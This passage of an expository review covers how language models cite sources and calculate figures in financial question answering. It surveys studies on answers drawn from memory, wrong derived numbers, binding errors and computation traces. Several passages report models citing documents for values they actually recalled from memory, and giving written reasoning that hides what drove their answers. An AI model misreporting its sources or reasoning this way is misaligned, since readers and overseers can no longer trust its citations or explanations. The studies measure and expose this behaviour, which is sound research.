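A more direct test is to change the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, chose a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages and asked the same question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it used its memory. For example, after they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the passages.

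The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3% for the largest one tested, with 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. Larger models store more facts, which probably explains much of the rise within the Qwen family. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

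Answering from memory instead of the source is sometimes reasonable, since a model should not readily accept a source that dates an event a century too late. When the researchers moved dates by 120 to 200 years, the two models answered from memory in 16.3% and 17.6% of cases. When they moved dates by only two to five years, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5%. The smaller changes are a better guide to how models handle a company's restated figures, because the new number looks as plausible as the old one.

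Automatic support checkers did not help separate claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. The standard entailment model scored between 45 and 55 on this task, where 50 is chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory and picking a source that agrees with its answer. That is a real problem in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. The checker should have flagged the wrong date and didn't, which is a serious weakness in a tool for checking financial figures.

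The researchers got better results by comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, but at most 45% of the claims flagged this way came from memory. The method mainly detects what a model could have remembered, but models usually follow the passages even when they remember something else. One model followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims it could produce unaided.

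### Memory and financial figures

Models remember a lot of financial data. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 answered questions about past share prices from memory with 85% average accuracy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced old economic and financial values almost exactly, even when told not to use information from after a given date.

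But a model that remembers a figure does not necessarily prefer it to the one in the document. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, changed the figures behind 99 questions about company filings and gave the altered evidence to six commercially hosted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models gave the answer that followed from the altered figures, with a valid citation, 99.7% of the time. When the researchers added the real figures as decoys, labelled with another period, unit or business segment, the rate was still 99.5%.

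This is the best evidence that memory is a minor problem in finance, and it comes from more capable models than the other tests. But the conditions were ideal, because the models received short extracts with exactly the facts they needed and had to name their evidence or decline to answer. When Du and Tang used an ordinary keyword search of the filings instead, about 10% of responses had the right value but citations that didn't fully support it. Some of those values may have come from memory, but the model may also have read the right table and left out a citation.

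A model can also rely on memory to choose where to look. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the pages that Anthropic's Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't come up in its searches. Going straight to a known site is often sensible, and financial analysts do the same to find company filings. However, these addresses failed more often than ones from search results, and a model can't have based a claim on a page it never opened.

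### Training models to stay with their sources

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers can directly reward claims that the retrieved documents support. Yin, Hu and colleagues did this at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026). A second model splits each response into single facts, each with a company or other entity, a metric, a value and a date, and checks them against the retrieved documents. The reward shrinks as the number of unsupported facts grows. The model being trained could avoid errors by saying very little, so it also gets a reward for stating at least as many facts as it did before training.

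The method raised scores slightly, by between 1.6 and 3.6 points on a 100-point scale across two models and two test sets, with GPT-4o as the grader. Of the remaining errors, 55% were missing dates and 28% were wrong dates. In a typical case of a wrong date, a model that had not yet had this training dated the earnings per share of the liquor company Kweichow Moutai to 15 May 2025, when the document gave 31 March.

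The measure that Yin and colleagues call faithfulness checks whether the documents support a claim, not whether the model used them. A figure recalled from memory earns the full reward if the documents happen to agree with it. The training may still make models rely on the documents more, since that is the easiest way to match them, but the study didn't test this.

Two other projects show that accuracy can hide poor grounding. Removing the grounding rewards from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model, raised its fabrication rate from 4.7% to 28.5% but lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. In *RSAT* (2026), a model answers questions about tables and cites individual cells. Without the reward for faithfulness, its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers got slightly better. It is unsurprising that grounding got worse when developers stopped rewarding what they measured,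 but anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed it.

Some citation rewards are not worth keeping throughout training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports and turned off its citation reward halfway through. The model's average score was 61.2, compared with 60.6 when the reward stayed on. But the model had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and the scores measure overall performance rather than citation quality alone.

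*SelfCite* (2025) comes closest to rewarding causal use. Its reward is the log of the model's probability of writing a statement given only the cited sentences, minus the log of that probability given everything except those sentences. Suppose the probability is 0.8 with only the cited sentences. If it falls to 0.1 without them, the reward is about 2.1 (the natural log of 0.8 ÷ 0.1). If it falls only to 0.7 because the model has memorized the fact, the reward is about 0.1.

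This measure is unreliable when several passages contain the same figure, as often happens in a 10-K, because removing the cited passage then makes little difference even if the model copied from it. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, methods that remove one passage at a time were only slightly better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried it.

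### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

One could object that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source, as long as the source supports the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate a statement from sources that contributed to the model's output. Someone who wants to know Harrow Tools' revenue only needs corroboration. If they open the right filing and find the figure, it makes no difference whether the model took it from that filing or reproduced it from training.

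The objection is right when someone checks every claim against the right source, but it is much weaker when people trust the citation without checking or check the claim against the wrong document. Suppose a model learned Harrow's original $500 million figure in training. If the system retrieves only the amended filing, which gives $460 million, the model might still write $500 million and cite the amended filing. A careful reader would catch this, but a hurried reader or an entailment model might miss it.

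The problem is worse if the system retrieves both filings. The model can then write $500 million from memory and cite the original 10-K, so the outdated figure passes any check of whether the cited source supports it. A model that relies on the documents could also use the wrong filing, but the restatement could at least change its answer.

Answering from memory also makes tests misleading. If a bank tests an assistant on filings from 2023, the model's memory will mostly match the documents, so the answers will be right and the citations will support them. The bank will learn little from this about how the assistant will handle a filing from last week.

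Checking for support is least useful when the output is a judgment. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that had to say whether to buy or sell a company's shares. In a document of 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), a paragraph disclosing a risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching, raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points. When unrelated text padded the document to 128,000 tokens, the effect was 0.4 points, no more than that of an irrelevant paragraph. The model could still report the disclosure for all twelve companies when asked directly. A larger model kept more of the effect, which fell from 10.5 points in the short document to 3.4 in the long one.

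An assistant like this could cite the loan condition correctly even if its recommendation would have been the same without that condition. Letting the model reason for longer didn't restore the effect, but restating the disclosure's key facts just before the decision raised it to 8.5 points in the longest documents. A firm can test its own assistant by changing a figure or removing a disclosure in a copy of a filing and asking the question again. If the answer should change and doesn't, the citation isn't evidence that the model used the filing.

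## How can a correctly cited answer contain a wrong number?

Apple's operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, rose from 31.51% in fiscal 2024 to 31.97% in fiscal 2025. Neither percentage appears in the company's income statement, so a model has to calculate them and can get them wrong even when it cites the right page. It may start from the wrong number, such as one for another year, another line item or only part of a group of companies. Current models do this much more often than they make arithmetic errors, which are rare.

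### Wrong answers from the right page

The income statement is on page 29 of Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025). Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, reprint it as a sample question for testing software that checks financial claims. These are the lines that matter here, in millions of dollars:

| Line item | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 416,161 | 391,035 |
| Gross profit | 195,201 | 180,683 |
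| Operating income | 133,050 | 123,216 |

Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue, which gives 133,050 ÷ 416,161 = 31.97% for 2025 and 123,216 ÷ 391,035 = 31.51% for 2024. The margin rose by 0.46 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 1.46% (0.46 ÷ 31.51).

Suppose someone asks an assistant how Apple's operating margin and operating income changed. It could give any of these wrong answers and cite page 29 for each:

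- Operating margin was 46.9% in 2025. This is the gross margin (gross profit divided by revenue), which leaves out costs such as research and administration.
- Operating margin fell from 31.97% to 31.51%. The percentages are right, but the model has swapped the years.
- Operating margin rose by 0.46%. A rise of 0.46% from 31.51% would bring it only to about 31.7%.
- Operating income rose by $9.8 million. The model has read millions as thousands, and the true increase is $9.8 billion.

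The last mistake wouldn't affect the margin, because both inputs would be too small by the same factor and the error would cancel out. An answer can therefore have the right percentage next to a dollar amount that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Minus signs are also easy to lose. Apple reports other income of (321), where the parentheses mean a net expense of $321 million. The reprint by Hall and colleagues omits the parentheses. A model that added the 321 to operating income would get a pre-tax income of $133,371 million instead of the correct $132,729 million.

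### Why a text check misses these errors

If a model copies a figure from a filing, a program can check it by searching the filing. But a figure the model calculated usually appears nowhere in the source. For Apple's operating margin, a search could even give the wrong verdict. Page 24 of the 10-K gives the gross margin percentage as 46.9%, but neither the income statement nor management's discussion of the results gives an operating margin. A program that searched those sections would accept the gross margin as the answer and reject the correct operating margin.

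In principle, a proper support check should reject all the wrong answers, because page 29 doesn't support any of them. The test by Rashkin and colleagues lets a statement follow from its source by arithmetic, and a judge who applied it strictly would fail an operating margin of 46.9%. But the judge would have to know what operating margin means, pick the right rows and columns, and do the division. The judge would then have worked out the answer independently, using the citation only to find the page.

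Entailment models, which are usually used in place of the judge, are poor at this. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, the standard model couldn't even reliably detect a changed number.

A model has to get six things right to produce a correct derived figure. The table shows how each can go wrong with Apple's figures.

| What must be right | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Entity | Giving the 75.4% gross margin of the services business as the gross margin of the whole company |
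| Line item | Using net income in place of operating income, which gives a margin of 26.9% |
| Period | Dividing 2025 operating income by 2024 revenue, which gives 34.0% |
| Unit | Dividing net income in millions by a share count in thousands, which gives earnings of less than one cent per share instead of $7.46 |
| Operation | Dividing the increase in operating income by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one, which gives growth of 7.4% instead of 8.0% |
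| Arithmetic | Working out 133,050 ÷ 416,161 as 31.79% |

Rerunning the model's own calculation would expose only the last of these mistakes.

An item missing from a sum is especially hard to spot. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million. That is exactly the sum of the company's cash, short-term investments, receivables and prepaid expenses, all of which are in the filing. The model had apparently left out inventory of $4,804 million, and the true total is $13,750 million.

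### Restoring a hidden number

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured such errors in *FAITH* without writing any questions. They took sentences from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, hid one number at a time and asked models to fill it in, using the company's original number as the correct answer. The model saw the sentences on either side and all the tables from management's discussion of the results. If the sentence gave revenue growth, for example, the model had to find revenue for both years in the tables and calculate the percentage.

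The method works only if the hidden number can be determined from the tables, so the researchers kept an item only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all rated it answerable. In a trial, financial experts agreed with 276 of 287 such unanimous ratings. The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers from 453 companies, with an average of 19 tables to search. The scoring allowed for differences in rounding and format, so "$1,230 million" and "$1.23 billion" counted as the same answer.

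The table gives the percentage of numbers that four of the 16 models restored correctly, by level of difficulty.

| Level | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup: copy one cell | 1,606 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Comparative: one metric across periods or categories | 635 | 94.0 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 40.9 |
| Bivariate: two metrics, as in a profit margin | 135 | 96.3 | 94.1 | 77.8 | 53.3 |
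| Multivariate: three or more metrics, or several steps | 10 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| All items | 2,406 | 91.9 | 95.6 | 89.2 | 37.0 |

The researchers took each item's level from the models that restored it correctly, so the twenty items with no level are probably ones that no model restored correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's 82.6% is probably a misprint, since its scores by level can't produce an overall score of 95.6%.

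Zhang and colleagues conclude that more complex calculations cause more errors. GPT-4.1's results on their smaller set of 300 numbers, where experts assigned the difficulty levels, fit that conclusion well. It got 93.9% of lookups right, 87.9% of comparisons, 72.7% of two-metric calculations and 37.5% of the hardest items. But in the main test, half of the 16 models did better on two-metric calculations than on simple lookups. The hardest level also has only eight items in the smaller set and ten in the main one, so one more correct answer would raise a model's score on that level by at least 10 percentage points.

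Scale errors may explain that odd result. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right digits but wrote, say, "$150" for $150 million, and correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. The answer to a lookup is often a dollar amount, while many two-metric calculations are ratios, in which the scale cancels out, as in Apple's margin.

The difficult items can require financial reasoning. In one item, a fund had bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount, and the venture had bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. They did not account for the mortgage that paid for most of the purchase. A table listed an 18.1% stake in Mohawk Commons and that stake's share of the mortgage, $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these figures to calculate a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted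 it from the price and took 90% of the remainder, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million.

Gemini's score involved a little luck. Dividing $7.2 million by 18.1% gives $39.8 million after rounding. If Gemini had used that figure, it would have answered $20.1 million, and the scoring would have counted the answer as an error even though the reasoning was sound.

All these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. The main test may also overstate how well the three strongest perform, because they were used to help choose its items.

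### Which step fails first

FAITH supplies the right tables, but a financial agent (a model that searches, reads and calculates over many steps by itself) also has to find them. Before designing their checker, Guan and colleagues took all 190 wrong answers from a public collection of 357 agent answers and had a language model label the earliest cause of each.

In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for financial indicators, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. The agents had to choose the formula, find the data on the web and do the calculation. The researchers then labelled the first error in 300 wrong answers, 100 each from agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-Max.

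| First error | Guan and colleagues, 190 answers | Yang and colleagues, 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing source data | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Wrong period | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| Mismatched entity, unit or measure | 4.2% | 7.6% (unit conversion only) |
| Wrong definition, formula or method | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Arithmetic or sign | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Answer to a different question | no such category | 1.0% |

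The category behind the 76.3% figure covers missing, wrong and unsupported evidence, which includes reading the wrong table in the right filing, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of the wrong answers had a bad citation. In one case, someone asked the agent how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. The agent took its figures from a table of total pre-tax income when it needed the table for continuing operations. It therefore reported an 8.9% fall in Walmart's non-US income, but the correct answer was a 65.6% rise.

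Arithmetic and sign errors are rare but can reverse the meaning of an answer. When asked how lower interest rates would affect Citibank's pension expense, one agent correctly added −27 and 21 to get −6, but then reported an increase of $6 million. Another agent correctly found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fall due after more than five years, but wrongly called this the majority.

The labels from Guan and colleagues are only a rough guide. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, assigned each one in a single call, and no human validated them. The categories also overlap, since an agent that copies last year's figure has made both a source error and a period error. This may be why the two studies differ so much on wrong periods.

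Even when fiscal years are labeled correctly, it can be hard to judge whether their figures are comparable. Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, a month after Tesla's fiscal 2024, so the two periods almost coincide. An agent's comparison of these two years is presented as an example of a period error, but matching the labels would have compared periods almost a year apart. Fiscal years can also differ in length. Apple's fiscal 2023 had 53 weeks and its fiscal 2024 had 52, so although Apple reports 2% growth in sales for 2024, its sales per week grew about 4%.

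Both studies found few arithmetic errors, and this is probably their most reliable result. But because they counted only the first error, they missed calculations that would also have failed when the data were already wrong. When Yang and colleagues gave the agents the formula and the raw data, accuracy on company and macroeconomic indicators was generally above 80% and often close to 100%. In the full task, the best system got only about 40% of all answers right. Indicators based on share price histories need long sequences of calculations, so they remained difficult even with the data supplied. The 2.7% figure therefore understates the problem for these indicators.

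### The right number for the wrong account

An agent can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this "right number, wrong account". In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, a number that does appear in a filing, but those shares belonged to just one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645.

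NumTrace has 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Software splits each agent's report into numerical claims and gives each claim three separate verdicts:

- Value: do the digits match the source, and is any calculation correct?
- Binding: does the number refer to the entity, accounting concept, period, unit and scope that the claim states? Scope separates, for instance, one firm's holding from its group's.
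- Support: is the cited source authoritative and current, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

The 256 shares pass on value and fail on binding and support. The other failures include these:

- Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's debt due within one year as $4,892 million. That was only the long-term debt falling due, and the total, with $63 million of bank loans, was $4,955 million.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took part of Microsoft's debt from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026. It answered $7,832 million instead of $9,227 million.
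- Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of JPMorgan's executive pay in thousands when it was in dollars, so $542 became $0.54 million.

The main measure is the share of checked claims that pass on value but fail on binding. For *N* claims, it is

(1/*N*) × Σ *V*(1 − *B*),

where *V* is 1 if a claim passes on value and 0 if it fails, and *B* is the same for binding. A claim adds 1 to the sum only if *V* is 1 and *B* is 0. The two overall pass rates are not enough to work this out. Suppose 100 claims include 80 that pass both checks, 10 that pass only on value and 10 that pass only on binding. Both pass rates are 90%, and the error rate is 10%. If instead 90 claims pass both checks and 10 fail both, the pass rates are still 90%, but the error rate is zero.

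The table gives this error rate as a percentage of the claims that the software could check.

| Subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Investment managers' holdings | 18.2 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| All | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

On ordinary financial statements, the two stronger models rarely made this mistake, consistent with Du and Tang's finding that models almost always chose the right figure over decoys from another period or unit. The holdings questions were much harder. They rely on Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their shares. The rules for reading it often don't appear beside the numbers. For example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars after that. A group's total includes an affiliated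 firm's shares only if the filings link them to the group in a particular way.

Agents did worst on group totals, where 42% to 49% of claims had the right binding, compared with 88% to 100% of claims about a single manager's position. They often gave one firm's holding as the group's total. In 24 of the 60 group questions (40%), no other firm's shares counted, so an agent that ignored affiliates would have got those right. The agents probably did little better than that. The questions cover only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

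Depending on the model, 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any check had the right number for the wrong account (a binding error). This share is partly due to the test's design. The value check ignores scale, so reading dollars as thousands counts as a binding error, as does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Excluding claims that failed only because a correct calculation gave the wrong result, the range is 54% to 72%.

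The agents could also make only six keyword searches for each question and read five passages from each search. In a separate trial with standard queries, that was enough to find all the necessary text for only 57% of questions. An agent that can open a whole filing may do better. Claude and GPT probably benefited from declining to answer about 17% of the items, compared with about 3% for DeepSeek.

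The checking software also makes mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues first examined a sample of 224 of Claude's apparent failures, 172 were scoring errors. Fixing these errors raised the share of Claude's claims with the right binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims from the three agents. Based on the analyst's verdicts, the overall share was 88.0%, close to the software's 90.6%.

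Comparing an answer with a known correct value would catch most of these errors, but a bank that already had the correct value wouldn't need the agent. The comparison would also miss errors that happen to produce the right answer. When asked about Apple's deferred pay in fiscal 2022, one agent took a 50% limit from the fiscal 2024 document. The limit was the same in both years, so the answer was right, but the same mistake would produce a wrong answer for a company that had changed its limit.

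## What does a computation trace prove?

A computation trace records the inputs and steps behind a calculated figure, often as a short program that a reader can rerun. If the rerun gives the same figure, the arithmetic is right. But the inputs may still come from the wrong year, or the formula may not fit the question. Current financial agents make these errors far more often than arithmetic errors.

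### Handing the arithmetic to a program

A model normally predicts the digits of "31.97%" as it predicts any other text. Developers can instead have the model write a program, which an interpreter (ordinary software that executes code) runs to calculate the result. The model still has to find the numbers and choose the formula, but it no longer does the division.

For the change in Apple's operating margin, the program could look like this:

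```python
revenue_2025 = 416161                 # check against page 29
revenue_2024 = 391035                 # check against page 29
operating_income_2025 = 133050        # check against page 29
operating_income_2024 = 123216        # check against page 29
margin_2025 = 100 * operating_income_2025 / revenue_2025   # not in the filing
margin_2024 = 100 * operating_income_2024 / revenue_2024   # not in the filing
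change = margin_2025 - margin_2024                         # not in the filing
print(round(change, 2))               # prints 0.46
```

A reader can check the first four lines against the income statement, including whether each variable name matches its number. The code would still run without an error if `revenue_2025` were set to the 2024 figure. The next two lines define operating margin, so checking them takes some knowledge of accounting. The subtraction is right only if the question asks for the change in percentage points rather than the relative change.

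The first programs of this kind used a much smaller language. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, published 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies, each with a program written by a finance professional. The language has ten operations. Six work on numbers (add, subtract, multiply, divide, compare and raise to a power), and four find the maximum, minimum, sum or average of a table row. "#0" stands for the result of the first step and "#1" for that of the second. The Apple calculation takes three steps:

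`divide(133050, 416161), divide(123216, 391035), subtract(#0, #1)`

The result is 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points. The researchers' best system answered 61.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 91.2% for finance professionals. A similar system that wrote the answer directly, without a program, got 0.3%.

That system needed thousands of training examples. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a general model could write such programs in Python after seeing only a few examples. On FinQA, OpenAI's Codex model got 40.4% of answers right when it reasoned in prose and 64.5% when it wrote programs. GPT-4's score rose from 58.2% to 74.0%. The gain was large even though the researchers allowed small rounding errors in the prose answers. They attribute it mainly to the models' poor arithmetic with large numbers, such as figures in the millions.

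In newer tests, programs help mainly with long calculations. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,238 financial problems, sorted by the length and complexity of the correct program. An answer had to be within 0.2% of the reference to count as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Hard, prose | Hard, program | Easy, prose | Easy, program |
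|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 88.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5 | 83.6 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 | 61.8 | 83.5 | 74.9 |

Models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, generally gained less on the hard problems. QwQ-32B-Preview did worse with programs, probably because it wrote them poorly. All these models are now old.

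Tang and colleagues also examined 80 problems that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program to solve but got wrong, and classed 32 of the failures as calculation errors. This category includes wrong units, signs, percentage formats and rounding. Having an interpreter do the arithmetic doesn't prevent these mistakes, because it runs the program as written.

Having models write programs has not solved FinQA either. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) reports 76.8% for a system that writes programs and searches repeatedly for evidence. That is only slightly better than GPT-4's early result, although the newer system also had to find the passages.

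### Three things called a trace

People use "trace" for three kinds of record, which offer very different guarantees:

- Written reasoning is a prose account of the steps. The model generates both the account and the final figure as text.
- An unexecuted program shows the calculation in code, but the figure in the answer is still the model's own text. A reader can run the code and compare the two.
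- An executed program supplies the figure. The interpreter runs the code, and software puts the output in the answer.

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026), a paper on financial calculations, cites their work. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

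More recently, Abbas and colleagues found that models usually cited a passage even for values they had recalled from memory, so an explanation that begins "According to page 29" can be wrong too.

Whether a model's stated reasoning matches how it reached its answer matters less for a calculation than for a judgment. If a written derivation names its inputs and every step is valid, the result follows from those inputs however the model found it, and a reader can check each step with a calculator. A reader can't check a recommendation to sell a company's shares this way, and the stated reasons may have had no effect on the decision.

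An executed program gives the strongest guarantee because its output is the reported figure, so the record can't describe a different calculation from the one that produced the figure. *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) describes a model trained to write Python for questions about financial tables and text, with the interpreter's output as the final answer.

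The guarantee covers only what the interpreter does. If a model rewrites the output as a sentence, it can still change the sign or unit, as the agent did when it turned a $6 million fall in Citibank's pension expense into an increase. The program must also contain the calculation, because `print(0.46)` alone gives the same output on every rerun without showing where 0.46 came from. Chen, Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When they asked for programs without giving examples, the model sometimes put its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter ignores. They discouraged this by lowering the probability of the "#" sign that opens a comment.

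### What a rerun establishes

Suppose a program applies a formula *f* to inputs *x* and reports *y*. A successful rerun shows that *f*(*x*) = *y*, but not that *x* contains the figures the question calls for or that *f* is the right formula.

Guan and colleagues give an example in which every input was genuine. Someone asked how significant the Resource Industries segment is to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. The agent divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The reference answer was 17.5%, which uses the combined revenue of the reportable segments. The agent had retrieved both denominators, and either calculation would pass a check that reran the arithmetic and searched the filing for the inputs.

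A program can also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. To detect this, Chen, Chen and colleagues measured both the execution accuracy and the program accuracy of FinQA systems. Execution accuracy is the share of programs that give the right result. Program accuracy is the share that are mathematically equivalent to the expert's program after symbols replace the numbers. Their best system scored 61.2% on execution accuracy and 58.9% on program accuracy.

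The difference of 2.4 points is not the share of lucky answers, because some questions have more than one valid method. Finance professionals had a larger gap, 91.2% against 87.5%. But one of the paper's own examples of a failed program does seem to give the right number. The question was how much the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares (shares that employees had not yet earned outright) changed between 2009 and 2010. The expert's program multiplied the number of shares by their value in each year and then calculated the change:

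(713 × 42 − 762 × 42) ÷ (762 × 42) = −6.4%

The system ignored the value per share:

(713 − 762) ÷ 762 = −6.4%

The two agree only because the value per share was $42 in both years. If it had risen to $50 in 2010, the total would have increased by 11.4%, and the system's program would still have reported a fall of 6.4%. A test that checks only final answers would count this program as a success.

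Some newer tests separate these outcomes. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) tests models on share price charts and checks separately whether the answer is right, whether the code runs and whether recorded evidence from the chart supports the answer.

### Why calculation errors seem both common and rare

Two studies appear to disagree about how often calculations go wrong. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that 28.4% of calculated claims were hallucinations, the highest rate of any claim type they measured. Yet of the 190 wrong agent answers that Guan and colleagues examined, only two (1.1%) began with an arithmetic or sign error.

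The main reason is that the percentages measure different things. Guo and colleagues measured how many calculated claims were wrong, while Guan and colleagues looked only at wrong answers and identified the first error in each. Suppose an assistant makes 100 calculated claims and gets 28 wrong, 27 because it used the wrong input or formula and one because it made a division error. Its error rate for calculated claims is 28%, but arithmetic caused less than 4% of the errors.

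A calculated claim inherits any mistake in its inputs. If an assistant uses revenue from the wrong year to calculate a margin, the margin counts towards the 28.4% hallucination rate that Guo and colleagues report, even if the division is correct. Guan and colleagues would attribute the same mistake to its earliest cause, the wrong period or source. Guo and colleagues also counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence neither supported nor contradicted it, so some of the claims in their 28.4% may be true.

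The two studies also looked at different systems. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers that Guo and colleagues studied, and the paper doesn't mention either model running code. The agents in the other study had tools for querying tables from filings, and those tools may have done some of the arithmetic.

Arithmetic accounted for 38.8% of the errors in Shu and colleagues' basic system. Having the model write programs removed 88% of those arithmetic errors, and extracting the wrong data then became the largest category of errors.

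Running code can greatly improve a system that still does arithmetic in prose, but it would prevent few errors in an agent like those Guan and colleagues studied. A trace from such an agent is useful mainly because it lists the inputs, so a person or another program can check them.

### Retrieving figures instead of text

Giving the program labelled figures instead of passages of text can reduce input errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a system called VeNRA that does this.

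VeNRA first turns filings into a ledger. Each row holds one fact, with its company, metric, value, unit, scale and period. Ordinary software reads the tables, and a language model proposes facts from the surrounding text and must copy the words that support each one. Software then checks that the quoted text or its number appears in the source and that the metric's name shares enough words with the passage. These checks rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts, or 29.7%.

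The ledger also separates actual results from limits and formulas. If a loan charges a benchmark interest rate plus 2.25%, a system might wrongly record 2.25% as the whole rate. VeNRA stores the formula as text and leaves the value blank, so a program can't use 2.25 as the interest rate.

To answer a question, VeNRA retrieves matching rows and some of the original text. A model writes a Python program, an interpreter runs it, and a second model turns the output into a sentence that cites the rows, so a language model still handles the final figure.

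Agand tested the retrieval method and the programs separately and together on questions from FinQA and two other financial collections. "Exact match" is the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer.

| Retrieval | Calculation | Exact match | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text search | Prose | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| VeNRA | Prose | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary text search | Program | 40.4% | 1.8% |
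| VeNRA | Program | 49.1% | 1.2% |

The abstract presents 1.2% as a "near-zero" hallucination rate, but the full system's answers didn't match the reference on more than half of the questions. Agand counted a hallucination only when a wrong answer contained a number with no basis in the source. A real figure from the wrong row or year might not count, although it would be a hallucination in the broader sense of a false claim. Some of the other failures were programs that didn't run, since 31.2% of the full system's programs failed on the first attempt.

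The test was also small. The paper's percentages imply about 171 questions, so the fall from 4.1% to 1.2% is a change from seven answers to two, which could be chance. The model that reasoned in prose is identified as Gemini 1.5 Pro in one place and Gemini 3 Flash in another, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The rise in exact matches from 67 to 84 is better evidence that the system helps. That gain came from combining the ledger with programs, since neither did much alone.

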